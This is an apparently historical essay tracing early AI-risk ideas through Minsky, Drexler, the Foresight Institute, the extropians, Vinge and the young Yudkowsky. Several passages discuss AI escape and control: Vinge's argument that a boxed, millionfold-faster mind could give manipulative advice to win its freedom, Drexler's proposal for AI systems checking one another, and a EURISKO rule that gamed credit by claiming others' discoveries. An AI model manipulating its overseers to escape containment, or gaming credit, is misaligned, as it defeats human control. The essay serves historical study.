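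Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2001) had described a very similar example in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In his "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", an AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", or material for computing, and wipes out humanity in the process. He didn't credit Minsky in that passage, and he introduced the example as a variant of one of the failures people most often asked about, so the idea may already have been going around. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that it "possibly originates" with Minsky. None of these texts is by Minsky, so the attribution is second-hand.

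The reasoning is easier to follow with symbols. Suppose that converting the Earth into computers would raise the machine's chance of finding a proof by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. Let $V$ be the value its goals place on a proof, and $C$ the cost they place on losing everything else. The machine would go ahead if:

$$\varepsilon V > C$$

If the machine's goals include only the proof, $C$ is zero and any improvement is enough. Yudkowsky made the same point in words, arguing that converting the whole solar system might help very little but would still be worthwhile to a machine whose goals ignored what was already there.

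Yudkowsky thought that giving a machine such a goal would take "sheer gibbering stupidity". People who ask for a proof want someone to be alive to read it. The designers' mistake would be to give the machine a final goal that people want as a means to other things. An AI that treated the proof as one way of serving people would see that killing them defeated the purpose.

That is a good answer to the example as it stands, but it requires designers to tell the machine what else people want. Minsky had argued in 1984 that people would find this hard because they don't fully know what they want.

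### The conversations of about 1990

In a historical note in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) recalled hearing a similar example from Minsky in about 1990, when Minsky was chairing his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water, and that in the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might convert the resources of the universe into computers.

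Chess is a good choice because the goal sounds so modest. There are roughly $5\times10^{44}$ legal positions. Suppose a machine stored the best move for each in a hundred carbon atoms, each weighing about $2\times10^{-26}$ kilograms. Its memory would weigh:

$$5\times10^{44}\times100\times2\times10^{-26}\ \text{kg}=10^{21}\ \text{kg}$$

This is roughly the mass of Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt, and far less than the mass of the universe. A machine that only had to fill in the table could stop there. It would go further only if its goal gave it a reason to, such as repeatedly checking its answers to be slightly more certain.

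Drexler's note is the closest thing to a first-hand source for this kind of example. He probably wasn't repeating the textbook, because he remembered the example as being about chess, not the Riemann hypothesis. Minsky may also have used several versions, or one of the two accounts may have the details wrong.

Three years later, in a London talk published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2018), Drexler said that he and Minsky "had some discussions on AI safety around 1990" and that Minsky had told him to write the ideas up. He admitted that he had only recently written them up, after decades of procrastination.

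The date is plausible, since Drexler received his doctorate in 1991. But both accounts are Drexler's, so the second does not independently confirm the first. He was recalling events from 25 and 28 years earlier, and "AI safety" may be a later name for whatever they discussed. The 2015 account deserves slightly more weight because it is more detailed and Minsky was still alive to dispute it, though there is no sign that he saw it. Drexler says he put off writing up the ideas, so there may never have been a document from 1990 to check his memory against.

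The conversation took place about four years after *Engines of Creation* came out, so it can't be the source of the book's warnings, even if Drexler remembered it perfectly. Drexler also dated his concern about AI risk to about 1977, when he began studying molecular technology. He said only that talking to Minsky "sharpened my understanding".

He added that the 2015 proposal grew out of strategies he had outlined to Minsky for managing AI systems that people couldn't trust. In the proposal, engineers ask a self-improving AI to build the smallest system that can still learn, with size measured by minimum description length (MDL), the least information needed to describe something. Plans for acting on the world take up information, so shrinking the system would tend to remove them. The engineers then teach the small system only what it needs for a particular job. A chess machine made this way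 would contain a lot of information about chess but none about asteroids. Drexler acknowledged that people might still combine safe parts into a dangerous whole.

### A talk to nanotechnologists

Minsky was much more cheerful in *Virtual Molecular Reality*, the talk in which he joked about signing Drexler's thesis. He mentioned Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), and the talk was published in 1995, so he probably gave it between those dates. Drexler introduced him, and the published text includes Minsky's answers to the audience.

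When someone asked whether people were going to become a new form of life, Minsky replied, "Yes, indeed." He found it appalling that so many people put up with the bodies and brains they had been given. He said a brain with trillions of connections could hold a seven-digit phone number but needed pencil and paper for one with an area code. The heart, in his account, depended on a few vulnerable arteries because of a quick fix evolution had made half a billion years earlier. Evolution could not go back and correct such mistakes, but people designing new forms for themselves would "describe our intentions along with the plans", although in 1984 he had thought that describing our intentions was the hard part.

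Minsky then said that people were approaching what Vinge called a "period of singularity", when they would have to decide where to move their minds. Tiny probes would read the knowledge in a brain and load it into a larger, more reliable one. Until then, people could only have themselves frozen and wait. Vinge had used "singularity" for a future that nobody could predict, whereas Minsky was describing one he wanted. He said he stopped there "for fear of scaring away" possible sponsors of nanotechnology research.

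That was partly a joke, but it suggests he thought about what an audience would accept. He may have done the same when he wrote the foreword to Drexler's book, although he had held back more enthusiasm from the sponsors, not a warning.

Someone else asked whether nanotechnology would develop a hacker culture. Minsky answered that there were "glorious prospects" and "dreadful prospects". He said things would have to stay open enough that people could catch anyone malicious before they did too much damage, and that this would not be easy. "We might have to give up our privacy," he said. He then wondered how many quasars were science-fair projects that had got out of hand.

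Here Minsky, like Drexler, was worried about misuse and accidents. Drexler also feared the police powers needed to prevent them, but Minsky didn't discuss who would do the watching or what would stop them from abusing their power. He was answering an audience question, so his remarks are weak evidence of a settled view. His optimism is better documented, since he also welcomed robots as humanity's heirs in a 1994 essay.

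### Misread goals and misused power

In the afterword, Minsky was mainly concerned with what happens between a person and a machine. The danger exists even with only one machine, a well-meaning owner, and nobody else trying to build another. Chapter 11 of *Engines of Creation* is mainly about competition, accidents with replicators, and governments that no longer need their people. Most of those dangers would remain even if every machine understood its instructions perfectly.

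Better design might prevent a machine from misreading its goals, but it would not restrain whoever owns the machine. The two problems can make each other worse, because a government that fears losing a race has less time to check what its machines will do.

The end of *True Names* raises the kind of question Drexler asked. One of the heroes, an elderly woman, has learned to copy herself into the network and may become immensely powerful. Her friend reflects that humanity's "future slavery or greatness rests on the goodwill of one or two persons". Discussing this ending, Minsky asked whether the copy would be the same person.

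Drexler continued to emphasize power. In 2018, when someone asked whether the big technology companies could be trusted to make AI follow human values, he said he worried more about "whether the organizations themselves are aligned with general goals". He was fairly hopeful about the problem of machines misunderstanding what people want. Developers could train a system to predict what people would think of a proposed action, and other systems could consult it before acting. This would help less with Minsky's problem of people who do not know what they want, though the system could at least report that opinion was divided.

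Drexler's warning in *Engines of Creation* allows for AI systems with bad goals, but Minsky's foreword does not explain how a reasonable request could lead to disaster, an argument that people encountered elsewhere.

One route was through Vinge's readers. In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (2010) reported that many internet veterans said *True Names* had influenced their ideas about how to run the internet. The questions he listed were about privacy, anonymity and multiple identities, not runaway programs. The novella's earliest readers, in 1981, also did not have Minsky's afterword.

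Russell and Norvig's textbook introduced AI students to the Riemann example. But the 2003 edition came out three years after Yudkowsky and his supporters founded the Singularity Institute, so it cannot explain why they were worried.

By 2012, AI-risk researchers were citing the afterword. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's successor), listed it among earlier discussions of the intelligence explosion. In a timeline of early ideas, Muehlhauser (2012) grouped it with *With Folded Hands* as a work about how easily a machine's goals can miss what people value. A history on the forum LessWrong connects it with later proposals for AI to work out what people would want if they thought further. That history draws on Muehlhauser's research, so all three sources may largely reflect one person's reading. They are good evidence that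 the afterword seemed relevant 28 years later, but not that the first people to worry about AI risk had read it.

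## The Foresight Institute and its circle

Readers of *Engines of Creation* who wanted to discuss it could join a student group at MIT or, from 1986, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped to found. The institute's newsletters and meeting programmes are some of the best evidence of which people in this report knew each other.

### From a student group to an institute

Peterson has called the MIT Nanotechnology Study Group the predecessor of the Foresight Institute. Garfinkel, who came across the group as a student, remembered its handouts showing atoms arranged into gears, bearings and computer parts. He wrote that the members assumed some such devices would work and wanted to know what the devices would do to medicine, industry and war, and what would happen if an army of tiny robots got out of control. Garfinkel called the members the forerunners of a "cult". Drexler replied that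 computer scientists saw the value of tiny, fast, controllable things and were used to technological revolutions.

By 1990 the group was bringing in experimental scientists. The MIT Nanotechnology Study Group's *MIT NSG IAP program* (1990) lists a two-day symposium with eleven experts. A Harvard researcher spoke about the rotary motors of bacteria, and a General Motors researcher spoke about carbon tubes 20 nanometres wide. An MIT professor of urban studies discussed how molecular engineering might affect privacy.

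Drexler and Peterson, a married couple who both had MIT degrees, had by then moved to California. According to MIT Technology Review, they founded Foresight in Palo Alto in 1986 to organise discussion of the technical and social effects of nanotechnology, which they considered inevitable. The institute later explained its purpose by citing a line from *Engines of Creation*, which said that people's chances would be better if they had "a sound set of ideas" ready before nanotechnology captured public attention.

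Drexler told Garfinkel's readers, "I have not advocated nanotechnology, I have advocated understanding it." In practice Foresight advocated both. It discussed the dangers but also gave prizes for progress. In 1994 Drexler said that education and the internet would bring nanotechnology sooner, and that Foresight was working on both. This fits his argument that a ban would only hand the lead to someone worse. That argument also gave the institute a reason to speed up a technology it considered dangerous.

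The Foresight Institute's *Foresight Update No 4* (1988) lists four advisers: Minsky, the physicist Gerald Feinberg, the writer and publisher Stewart Brand, and Arthur Kantrowitz, who had submitted Drexler's 1981 paper. Kantrowitz had also proposed a "science court", in which experts would argue disputed facts before impartial judges. Drexler built on that idea in *Engines of Creation*.

### What Minsky did as an adviser

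After Minsky's death, Peterson wrote that Minsky had advised Foresight from its earliest days, and the study group before that. The 1988 newsletter gives some idea of what his advising involved. In it, Foresight thanked Minsky "for encouragement", Feinberg "for talking to the press", and Brand for spreading the word.

In 1993, Minsky was one of eleven judges for the first Feynman Prize in Nanotechnology. They gave the $5,000 prize to Charles Musgrave, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Foresight Institute, 1993). Musgrave had made a computer model of a molecular tool for pulling hydrogen atoms off a workpiece. Drexler's critics wanted to see specific chemical steps of this kind, although this one was still only a model.

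Minsky also spoke at Foresight's meetings. His talk to nanotechnologists appeared in the proceedings of the November 1992 conference, so he almost certainly gave it there. In May 1997 he was scheduled for an hour at a members' weekend, which was off the record. Peterson (1997) said in *Archive of Announcements for May 2-4, 1997, Senior Associate Gathering* that one never knew what Minsky's subject would be.

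Minsky was still listed as an adviser in July 2013, according to SourceWatch's *Foresight Institute*. These records show that he had a long and friendly connection with the institute, lending his name, judging a prize and giving talks, but not that he set its policy. He was not among the people who met in 1999 to draft its safety guidelines.

### The newsletter and the conferences

The 1988 newsletter reported that Drexler had just taught a ten-week course on nanotechnology to about fifty students at Stanford. It also covered subjects beyond molecular machines. Peterson proposed freezing tissue from endangered species so that future machines could restore them. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist, discussed how much a person remembers, which is relevant to how hard it would be to build an artificial mind.

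Merkle was reporting the work of Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research. Landauer had analysed experiments in which people looked at pictures, read text or listened to music, and later took tests on it. By comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material, he estimated that people store about two bits a second. For someone who is awake for two-thirds of seventy years, this gives:

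$$2\ \text{bits/s}\times1.5\times10^{9}\ \text{s}=3\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\approx 375\ \text{megabytes}$$

Merkle concluded that a machine with human abilities might need little more hardware than people had in 1988, if they knew how to organise it. He admitted that Landauer had not measured skills such as riding a bicycle, or the working memory people use while thinking. Landauer's figure is close to the one Minsky later gave for the size of a mind.

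The newsletter also reached non-subscribers through Usenet, an early network of online forums. In April 1989 J. Storrs Hall, who ran the nanotechnology discussion group there, posted this issue to the group with Foresight's permission.

Local groups also held meetings. In February 1989 the Seattle Nanotechnology Study Group helped sponsor a three-day conference, which the physicist John Cramer described to science fiction readers in *Report on Nanocon 1* (1989). Foresight held its first conference on 27–29 October. In *First Foresight Conference on Nanotechnology*, Merkle (1989) had announced an invitation-only meeting of about 150 people at Stanford, but an earthquake ten days before the conference forced the organisers to move the sessions to a hotel in Palo Alto.

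The Foresight Institute's *1989* records 150 attendees from three continents. A chemist from DuPont presented a protein designed from scratch, and a researcher from IBM showed how to pin single molecules to a surface. Merkle discussed how to control self-replicating systems. Kantrowitz argued for open research, and the economist Gordon Tullock considered the effects on the economy. Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems asked what people could do with a trillion processors. In 2000 he became one of the best-known critics of self-replicating technology.

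Foresight held a second research conference in 1991. In 1992 it held its first general conference, for investors, students and policymakers as well as scientists. Seventeen more technical conferences followed between 1993 and 2014. Chemists and physicists could attend these without accepting everything in *Engines of Creation*, so attendance is weak evidence that someone shared Drexler's fears.

### What members discussed in private

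The gatherings for "Senior Associates" are better evidence of shared interests. These members pledged at least $250 a year for five years. More than seventy attended in October 1994, according to *10/21/94 Foresight Gathering* (Vetter, 1994). Steve Vetter, one of the speakers, wrote this account from another member's notes. Foresight advertised a May 1999 gathering for 200 people.

At the 1994 meeting, Drexler said that anyone relying on nanotechnology should plan on waiting twenty years, while anyone worried that a competitor would get it first should plan on ten. He then explained the singularity, saying that the great steps in the history of life and technology had come at ever shorter intervals, so the next might be extremely abrupt. He asked who had children under five, and said the children would probably go through puberty and the singularity at the same time.

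Someone objected that AI researchers had made similar promises. Drexler answered that AI still faced fundamental scientific questions, such as what intelligence is, while nanotechnology needed only engineering. Since then, AI has advanced a great deal without settling that question, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. Drexler had argued in 1986 that automated engineering did not depend on knowing what intelligence is.

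The members also discussed how to control nanotechnology. James Bennett, one of Foresight's directors, reviewed the history of export controls and concluded that they could only delay the spread of technology. Drexler, Merkle and Miller led a session on computer security. Drexler compared software with molecular machinery, because both can copy themselves and are limited more by design than by physics. He thought trustworthy computing could be a model for controlling nanotechnology.

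### Hypertext and public criticism

Drexler wanted better ways for people to find out when an argument had failed. In *Engines of Creation* he had proposed hypertext publishing, in which readers could attach a criticism to any document and later readers would find it there. On the World Wide Web, a critic can link to a page, but people reading that page do not see the criticism unless the page's owner links back to it.

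The leading hypertext project in the 1980s was Xanadu, which Ted Nelson had begun in the 1960s. In 1988 the software company Autodesk bought 80 percent of the Xanadu company. Autodesk's chairman, John Walker, told Foresight that Drexler's book had helped persuade Autodesk to buy the stake. Xanadu planned to release a product within 18 months, but it still had not released one when Autodesk gave up on the project in 1992.

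In 1995 Drexler called for adding the missing functions to the Web. At the 1997 gathering, Peterson and three others reported on their "Web Enhancement" project. The Foresight Institute considers its 1996 dispute with *Scientific American* a small success for the same idea. A reporter had written sceptically about one of its conferences, and Foresight responded in detail online, which started a long public debate.

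Drexler's exchange with Garfinkel in 1990 shows what hypertext could and could not do. Drexler answered numbered points "in a hypertext style", and the magazine printed each man's replies. Garfinkel said that some of the ring-shaped molecules in Drexler's computer would fall apart even at very low temperatures. Drexler replied that they break down only when two meet in a certain position, and that the machine would hold them apart. He added that Danheiser, the chemist Garfinkel had quoted against him, now agreed. Readers could see the objection and the answer side by side, but they had only Drexler's word that Danheiser had changed his mind. Neither man persuaded the other about whether the machines would work.

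### Markets of software agents

In 1988 Drexler and Mark S. Miller, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, published three papers on computing in a collection called *The Ecology of Computation*. The byline gives Drexler's affiliation as MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which Minsky had co-founded.

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) considered how to coordinate a complex system when nobody knows everything happening in it. Trade is one way societies have long dealt with this problem. Prices allow a baker to respond to a poor wheat harvest without hearing about it. Miller and Drexler proposed that programs should likewise charge one another for their services and pay for the computing resources they use. They called such systems "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace.

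One of the companion papers, *Incentive Engineering* (1988), explains how this could work. The computer auctions its processor time. An urgent program can bid high at once, while a less urgent one can start low and raise its bid as it waits, so it eventually gets a turn.

Programs also pay rent for storage, which helps clear out useless data that would otherwise be kept. A computer normally deletes data when nothing refers to it any more. But if two useless objects on different machines refer only to each other, both may survive forever, because something still refers to each of them. If each object must pay rent, and objects charge the programs that need them kept, the useless pair has no outside income. If they have 10 credits between them and their combined rent is 2 credits an hour, they will run out of money in five hours, however much they pay each other. The machines' owners can then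 delete them, and neither owner has to trust the other or inspect the other's machine.

The remaining paper, *Comparative Ecology*, is about evolving AI. In it, Miller and Drexler (1988) compared living ecosystems, markets and EURISKO as ways to produce systems more capable than people could design directly. They favoured what they called a direct market, in which the programs themselves trade.

A market would give some protection against what happened in EURISKO, where one rule gained credit by writing its name on other rules' discoveries, because an agent in a market earns money only if another agent chooses to pay it. But buyers can be deceived, and agents will learn to sell whatever buyers reward, whether or not it is useful to people. The market also has to be secure, because an agent that can steal has no need to trade, which helps explain why Miller worked on computer security.

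Like Minsky's society of mind, the scheme produces intelligent behaviour from many limited agents, but Miller and Drexler took their method of coordination from economics. The papers are therefore good evidence that Drexler was thinking about how to organise AI in the late 1980s, and weaker evidence that he was following Minsky.

### The overlap with the extropians

Several people in Foresight's circle were also active among the extropians. In the early 1990s the magazine *Extropy* interviewed Miller and published an article by Merkle on copying human minds into computers. It also published Robin Hanson, later an economist, on betting markets for scientific questions. Like Drexler's hypertext, Hanson's proposal was meant to discourage people from continuing to defend bad claims.

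Hanson's writing for *Extropy* does not make him a member of the movement, and the programme of the 1997 gathering does not list him. The connection is clearer for Greg Burch, a lawyer who helped to run the Extropy Institute and took part in Foresight's 1999 workshop on safety. The 1997 programme includes a talk on "Technolibertarianism" by Dave Krieger, another contributor to *Extropy*. An archive of the extropians' email list contains Foresight's announcement of its guidelines, so people on the list could follow Foresight's work without attending its events. The Singularity Institute made some of its early contacts through Foresight events.

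Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of the singularity, later became an adviser to the Foresight Institute. In the institute's *Kurzweil, Gilmore join Foresight Board of Advisors*, he said he was excited to "strengthen" his relationship with it, which suggests that he already had ties there. The remark isn't evidence that he took any of his ideas from the institute.

### The guidelines on safe development

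Foresight's members had discussed safety rules since the 1980s. Russell Mills remarked in the 1988 newsletter that "we do not want self-reliant assemblers". He wanted machines that could not work or copy themselves without information, energy or help from people.

In February 1999, twelve people, including Drexler, Peterson, Merkle and Miller, met for a weekend in Monterey, California, to turn such ideas into guidelines. Foresight published the first public version in June 2000. The guidelines concentrated on the design of the machines, whereas *Engines of Creation* had relied on sealed laboratories and active shields.

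The central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines suggested several ways for developers to ensure this:

- Make a replicator depend on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature, so that it starves if it escapes.
- Send its instructions by broadcast from outside, so that it stops copying itself when the signal stops.
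- Encrypt any blueprint it carries, so that a copying error scrambles the instructions and cannot produce a slightly different working machine.
- Keep records of what replicating systems make, and program the machines to stop working after a set date.

The encryption rule is meant to prevent evolution. When a bacterium copies its DNA with a small error, the result may still live, and natural selection can then favour it. If a replicator's copying errors are always fatal, no variants survive for selection to favour.

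These rules are sensible protection against accidents, but they were voluntary. In the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Jim Von Ehr, head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, hoped that professional ethics would lead developers to accept them. He also thought that funding agencies, including military ones, should fund only researchers who pledged to follow them. Zyvex supported the guidelines, but two of its senior scientists had helped prepare them, so its support is weak evidence that other developers would accept them.

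Critics objected that the guidelines were premature. Biologists were already doing genetic engineering experiments when they agreed on safety rules in 1975, but in 2000 nobody had a replicator to regulate, and most scientists doubted that anyone could build one. Even Neil Jacobstein, who led much of the later drafting, asked in *Technical Considerations in the Foresight Guidelines for Nanotechnology Development* whether the guidelines were justified in calling such machines feasible.

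Other critics thought that the guidelines addressed the wrong danger, because someone who wanted a weapon would ignore them and a machine that never copied itself could still disrupt economies or start an arms race. Some also argued that defending against hostile replicators might require other replicators, which nations should develop under a treaty. Foresight kept revising the guidelines until 2006. By then Drexler had concluded that manufacturers did not need free-living replicators.

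### How molecular manufacturing became a taboo

McCray calls Drexler and O'Neill "visioneers", people who combined a grand picture of the future with detailed engineering and built a public following for it. Foresight did much of the work of building Drexler's following. *My Visit to the Foresight Institute* (2006), an outside researcher's account of examining its archive, describes two tightly packed file drawers of press clippings going back to 1986. It concludes that this coverage prepared the ground for the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme launched in 2000. The clippings are good evidence of public interest, but they cannot show what persuaded the officials who set up the programme.

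The initiative then paid for almost none of the work Foresight wanted. In 2004 Drexler argued that the researchers and officials behind it had made molecular manufacturing taboo because they feared that public alarm about self-copying machines would endanger their funding.

The main objection to funding molecular manufacturing was about feasibility. Smalley, who had urged Congress to support the National Nanotechnology Initiative, said that the machines could not work. In 2006 the National Research Council's committee made the milder objection that nobody could predict their performance with confidence.

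Scientists could easily have felt both fear and disbelief. According to Foresight's own history, they did not want people to expect medical miracles they saw no way to perform, or to blame them for dangers they considered impossible. A chemist who felt this way would have had good reason to avoid Drexler, even without a coordinated effort to exclude him.

The wide official definition of nanotechnology is poor evidence of such an effort. By November 1987 a British trade journal was already using the word for manufacturing and measurement at scales from 0.1 to 100 nanometres. This definition covered much existing research, and much of that research could lead to products sooner than an assembler could. The Foresight Institute's *A brief history of nanotechnology* adds that enthusiasm for these early products became confused with the long-term goal. The taboo also weakened, and about thirty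 years after Foresight's founding an office of the US Department of Energy was promoting atomically precise manufacturing.

### Foresight's turn to AI

Foresight was interested in AI from the start, and in the 1988 newsletter it promised an article on "AI Directions" in the next issue. It started a blog in May 2000 and used the first post to announce a paper on how to build an AI that could rewrite its own code. A 2010 conference covered the combination of molecular manufacturing and human-level AI, and workshops in 2016 and 2017 covered how AI could help scientists control matter atom by atom.

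In its fortieth-anniversary account of the 1989 conference, Foresight says that self-reproducing machinery is still out of reach, and it connects molecular manufacturing to AI. By 2025 the institute was also giving grants for AI safety research, including work on computer security and on cooperation among many AI systems.

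## How the ideas reached the first singularitarians

Dated texts are better evidence of how the ideas spread than personal connections are. Many people in Foresight's circle knew one another, but people can attend the same meetings without taking ideas from each other. The most useful texts are Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity, the extropians' magazine and email list, and the messages in which the young Eliezer Yudkowsky named the books that had changed his life.

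### Vinge's answer to Drexler

Vinge presented his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA symposium in March 1993. A slightly changed version appeared that winter in *Whole Earth Review*, the magazine that had printed Garfinkel's critique of nanotechnology. Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, from large networks and their users, from close links between people and machines, or from biological improvements to the brain. Such minds would create still more intelligent ones, at ever shorter intervals.

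He credited Drexler with "spectacular insight" into how far technology might go. He also repeated Drexler's warning that governments with such technology might decide they no longer needed citizens, which suggests he had read beyond the chapters on assemblers. Like Drexler, he thought a ban would only ensure that someone else developed the technology first.

As Vinge understood him, Drexler wanted to keep superhuman machines behind physical barriers or bind them with rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge thought neither method would work.

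Against physical barriers, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over several years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Drexler had calculated the same millionfold speed for an electronic brain. At that speed, a year of thought takes:

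$$\frac{3.15\times10^{7}\ \text{s}}{10^{6}}\approx 32\ \text{s}$$

The prisoner could therefore plan for ten years in just over five minutes of the masters' time. If the masters took a day to consider a piece of advice, the prisoner would have 2,700 years to prepare the next one.

Vinge argued that any rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the dangerous version. Drexler had made much the same argument against banning the research, and Vinge used it against Drexler's own remedy.

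The argument about rules is the stronger of the two, because the story of the prisoner assumes that the prisoner wants to get out. Readers accept this because they would want to get out themselves. A machine built to answer questions would need some reason to want anything else, and Vinge didn't explain where that reason would come from.

Vinge also left out an important part of Drexler's plan, in which AI systems of different designs would check one another. Systems as fast as the one they were checking would not have the masters' handicap of thinking more slowly than their prisoner. They might still all make the same mistakes, as the programs written by students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, but that is a different problem from the one Vinge described.

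Vinge called a mind that is only faster than ours "weakly superhuman". He doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would give it any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years. A strongly superhuman mind would differ from ours as ours differs from a dog's. Drexler's fast electronic engineer is weakly superhuman, and Vinge thought we could better predict the future by considering strongly superhuman minds.

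Vinge conceded that the singularity might never happen. In August 1992 the company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than generally believed, which could leave the computers of 1992 short by a factor of ten billion. If they were right, Vinge thought, hardware would stop improving early in the twenty-first century because people could not automate its design, and the singularity would never occur.

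Vinge had hoped to find a safer route in what he called intelligence amplification, which would make people more intelligent by connecting them more closely to computers. But one of his reviewers pointed out that this could create "a rather sinister elite". Humans also evolved through millions of years of deadly competition, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human one. By the end he said only that the approach deserved consideration.

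### What the extropians read and argued about

The extropians came across nanotechnology and thinking machines together. Reboil's *Extropy*, an index of their magazine, lists 17 issues. For the second, the editor Max O'Connor (later Max More) wrote a column called "Nanotechnology News" and reviewed *Mind Children*, Moravec's 1988 book on robots as humanity's successors. J. Storrs Hall, who ran the nanotechnology group on Usenet, contributed six articles to the magazine. Neural's *Extropy n.2* reproduces the contents of a 1993 issue, which include a piece by Hall on nanocomputers and Moravec's "Pigs in cyberspace".

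Contents pages show what subscribers could read but aren't good evidence of what they believed. An outsider's account in The Observer (March 1995) presented nanotechnology as one of the extropians' many enthusiasms, along with cryonics, comic books and the economics of Ayn Rand and Friedrich Hayek. It also described their T-shirts and special handshake.

By November 1996, at least one enthusiast considered nanotechnology a smaller subject than intelligence enhancement. In a message that month titled *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*, addressed to someone quoted on nanotechnology in a press article, the writer complained that this person knew about the "materialist Utopia" but not about the "far more powerful" technologies for enhancing intelligence. The message included a short introduction to the singularity.

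The introduction assumes that computing power doubles every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, they double their own speed in eighteen months of their own time, which takes half as long by the clock after each doubling. In months, the total is:

$$18+9+4.5+2.25+\dots=36$$

Computing power would therefore go "to infinity" three years after computers matched human researchers. The writer estimated that the brain performed $10^{17}$ operations a second and the computers of the day $10^{12}$. Closing that 100,000-fold gap would take about 16.6 doublings, or 25 years. Adding the last three years gives 2024, close to the writer's answer of 2025.

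The sum is correct, but it assumes that nothing slows the doublings. Drexler's estimate had stopped at the limits set by heat and the speed of signals. The writer also treated fast hardware as if it were a researcher, which ignores the problem of software.

In September 1998 the list held a long debate on the singularity, and Vinge took part, so members could ask him directly what he thought. In Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Hal Finney opened by asking whether people could understand posthumans at all. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky and Vinge all replied.

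Drexler and Minsky were certainly known to the extropians. *A double feature on the Extropians*, a much later forum link-post, counts them among the movement's prominent members, but that is hard to support from these records. Neither man is among the frequent contributors whom Reboil names or the eight people in the 1998 selection.

### The books Yudkowsky read

Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition: Science Slightly over the Edge* (1990) brought Drexler, Minsky and Moravec to general readers. Regis later interviewed Drexler and Smalley for *Wired*. The EA Forum's *Eric Drexler* page still lists the book as further reading.

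In a message of 29 November 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading it when he was "10 or 11". He called it his first real introduction to transformational technology in the present day, after three or four years of reading science fiction. JewAge's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* dates his birth to September 1979, so he would have read it in 1990 or 1991.

A month later, in a message of 30 December, Yudkowsky (1998) named Regis's book, then Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which he thought he had read at 14, and then Vinge's *True Names and Other Dangers*, which he had read at 16. He joked that people must read them in that order. Regis would make them enthusiastic while they were too young to be critical. Once they appreciated how important AI was, Hofstadter would give them detailed knowledge and a feeling for the beauty of mathematics, and Vinge would then turn them into fanatics. There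 is no reason to doubt the list of books, although the theory was a joke.

Yudkowsky therefore seems to have met Drexler's ideas through a journalist rather than in *Engines of Creation*. In a hostile essay, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) also writes that Yudkowsky learned about transhumanism and the singularity from Regis and Vinge. Watkins refers to Yudkowsky's autobiography, so this account is probably not independent. The 1998 messages are stronger evidence, because Yudkowsky wrote them at 19, only about eight years after reading the first book. They don't show whether he read Drexler later.

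The title of the Vinge book also matters, because only some editions of the novella had Minsky's afterword, which warned about careless wishes. In *Re: True Names*, a January 1995 post to another mailing list, Gillogly (1995) distinguished three versions. He owned the original 1981 paperback, which paired the novella with a story by George R. R. Martin, and the Bluejay Books edition, which had the afterword. The third was the collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, which he thought Baen had published.

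Catalogue entries are consistent with his account. The 1984 Bluejay edition of Vinge's novella advertised Minsky's afterword on its front cover, and Author Wars' *Afterword (True Names)* lists the afterword only under that edition. The 1987 Baen collection had introductions by Vinge, according to Author Wars' *True Names ... and Other Dangers*. Risingshadow's *True Names and Other Dangers* lists five stories in the collection and no afterword.

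So the book that made Yudkowsky a "fanatic" at 16 almost certainly did not contain Minsky's warning. Minsky put a revised copy of the afterword online, so Yudkowsky could have found it later, but it can't explain his conversion. Reading Vinge in 1995 or 1996 made him want to bring the singularity about rather than worry about it.

### A race between AI and nanotechnology

Yudkowsky grew up favoring technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled reading Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out* at nine. Like O'Neill with his space colonies, Pournelle was answering the Club of Rome and others who predicted that the Earth would soon run out of resources. Yudkowsky learned from the book to distrust anyone who said that technology had risks as well as benefits. He assumed such people wanted either easy applause or regulations that would stifle the technology.

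Yudkowsky's confidence first weakened in 1997 or 1998, during a debate among his fellow enthusiasts about whether attack would be easier than defence once molecular nanotechnology existed. Some thought defence would be easy and talked of unbreakable walls of diamond-like material. He replied that diamond cannot withstand a nuclear weapon and that attack had beaten defence since 1945. He added that people could not even secure computer networks, where they can observe and control every one and zero, so they were unlikely to do better with programmable matter.

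He addressed the same question Drexler had answered with his active shields, and reached a gloomier conclusion. He wrote that by the end of the debate he had noticed that the survival of intelligent life from Earth was at stake. Until then he had thought that only individual lives were at risk.

He concluded from this that people had to develop AI as fast as possible, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. Besides the premise about attack and defence, his conclusion requires that nobody can stop nanotechnology, that AI can protect people from it, and that the AI itself is safe.

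Suppose that nanotechnology would kill everyone with probability $n$, and AI with probability $a$. If nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both. If AI comes first and goes well, it removes the danger from nanotechnology. The chances of disaster are then:

$$\text{nanotechnology first: } n+(1-n)a\qquad\qquad\text{AI first: } a$$

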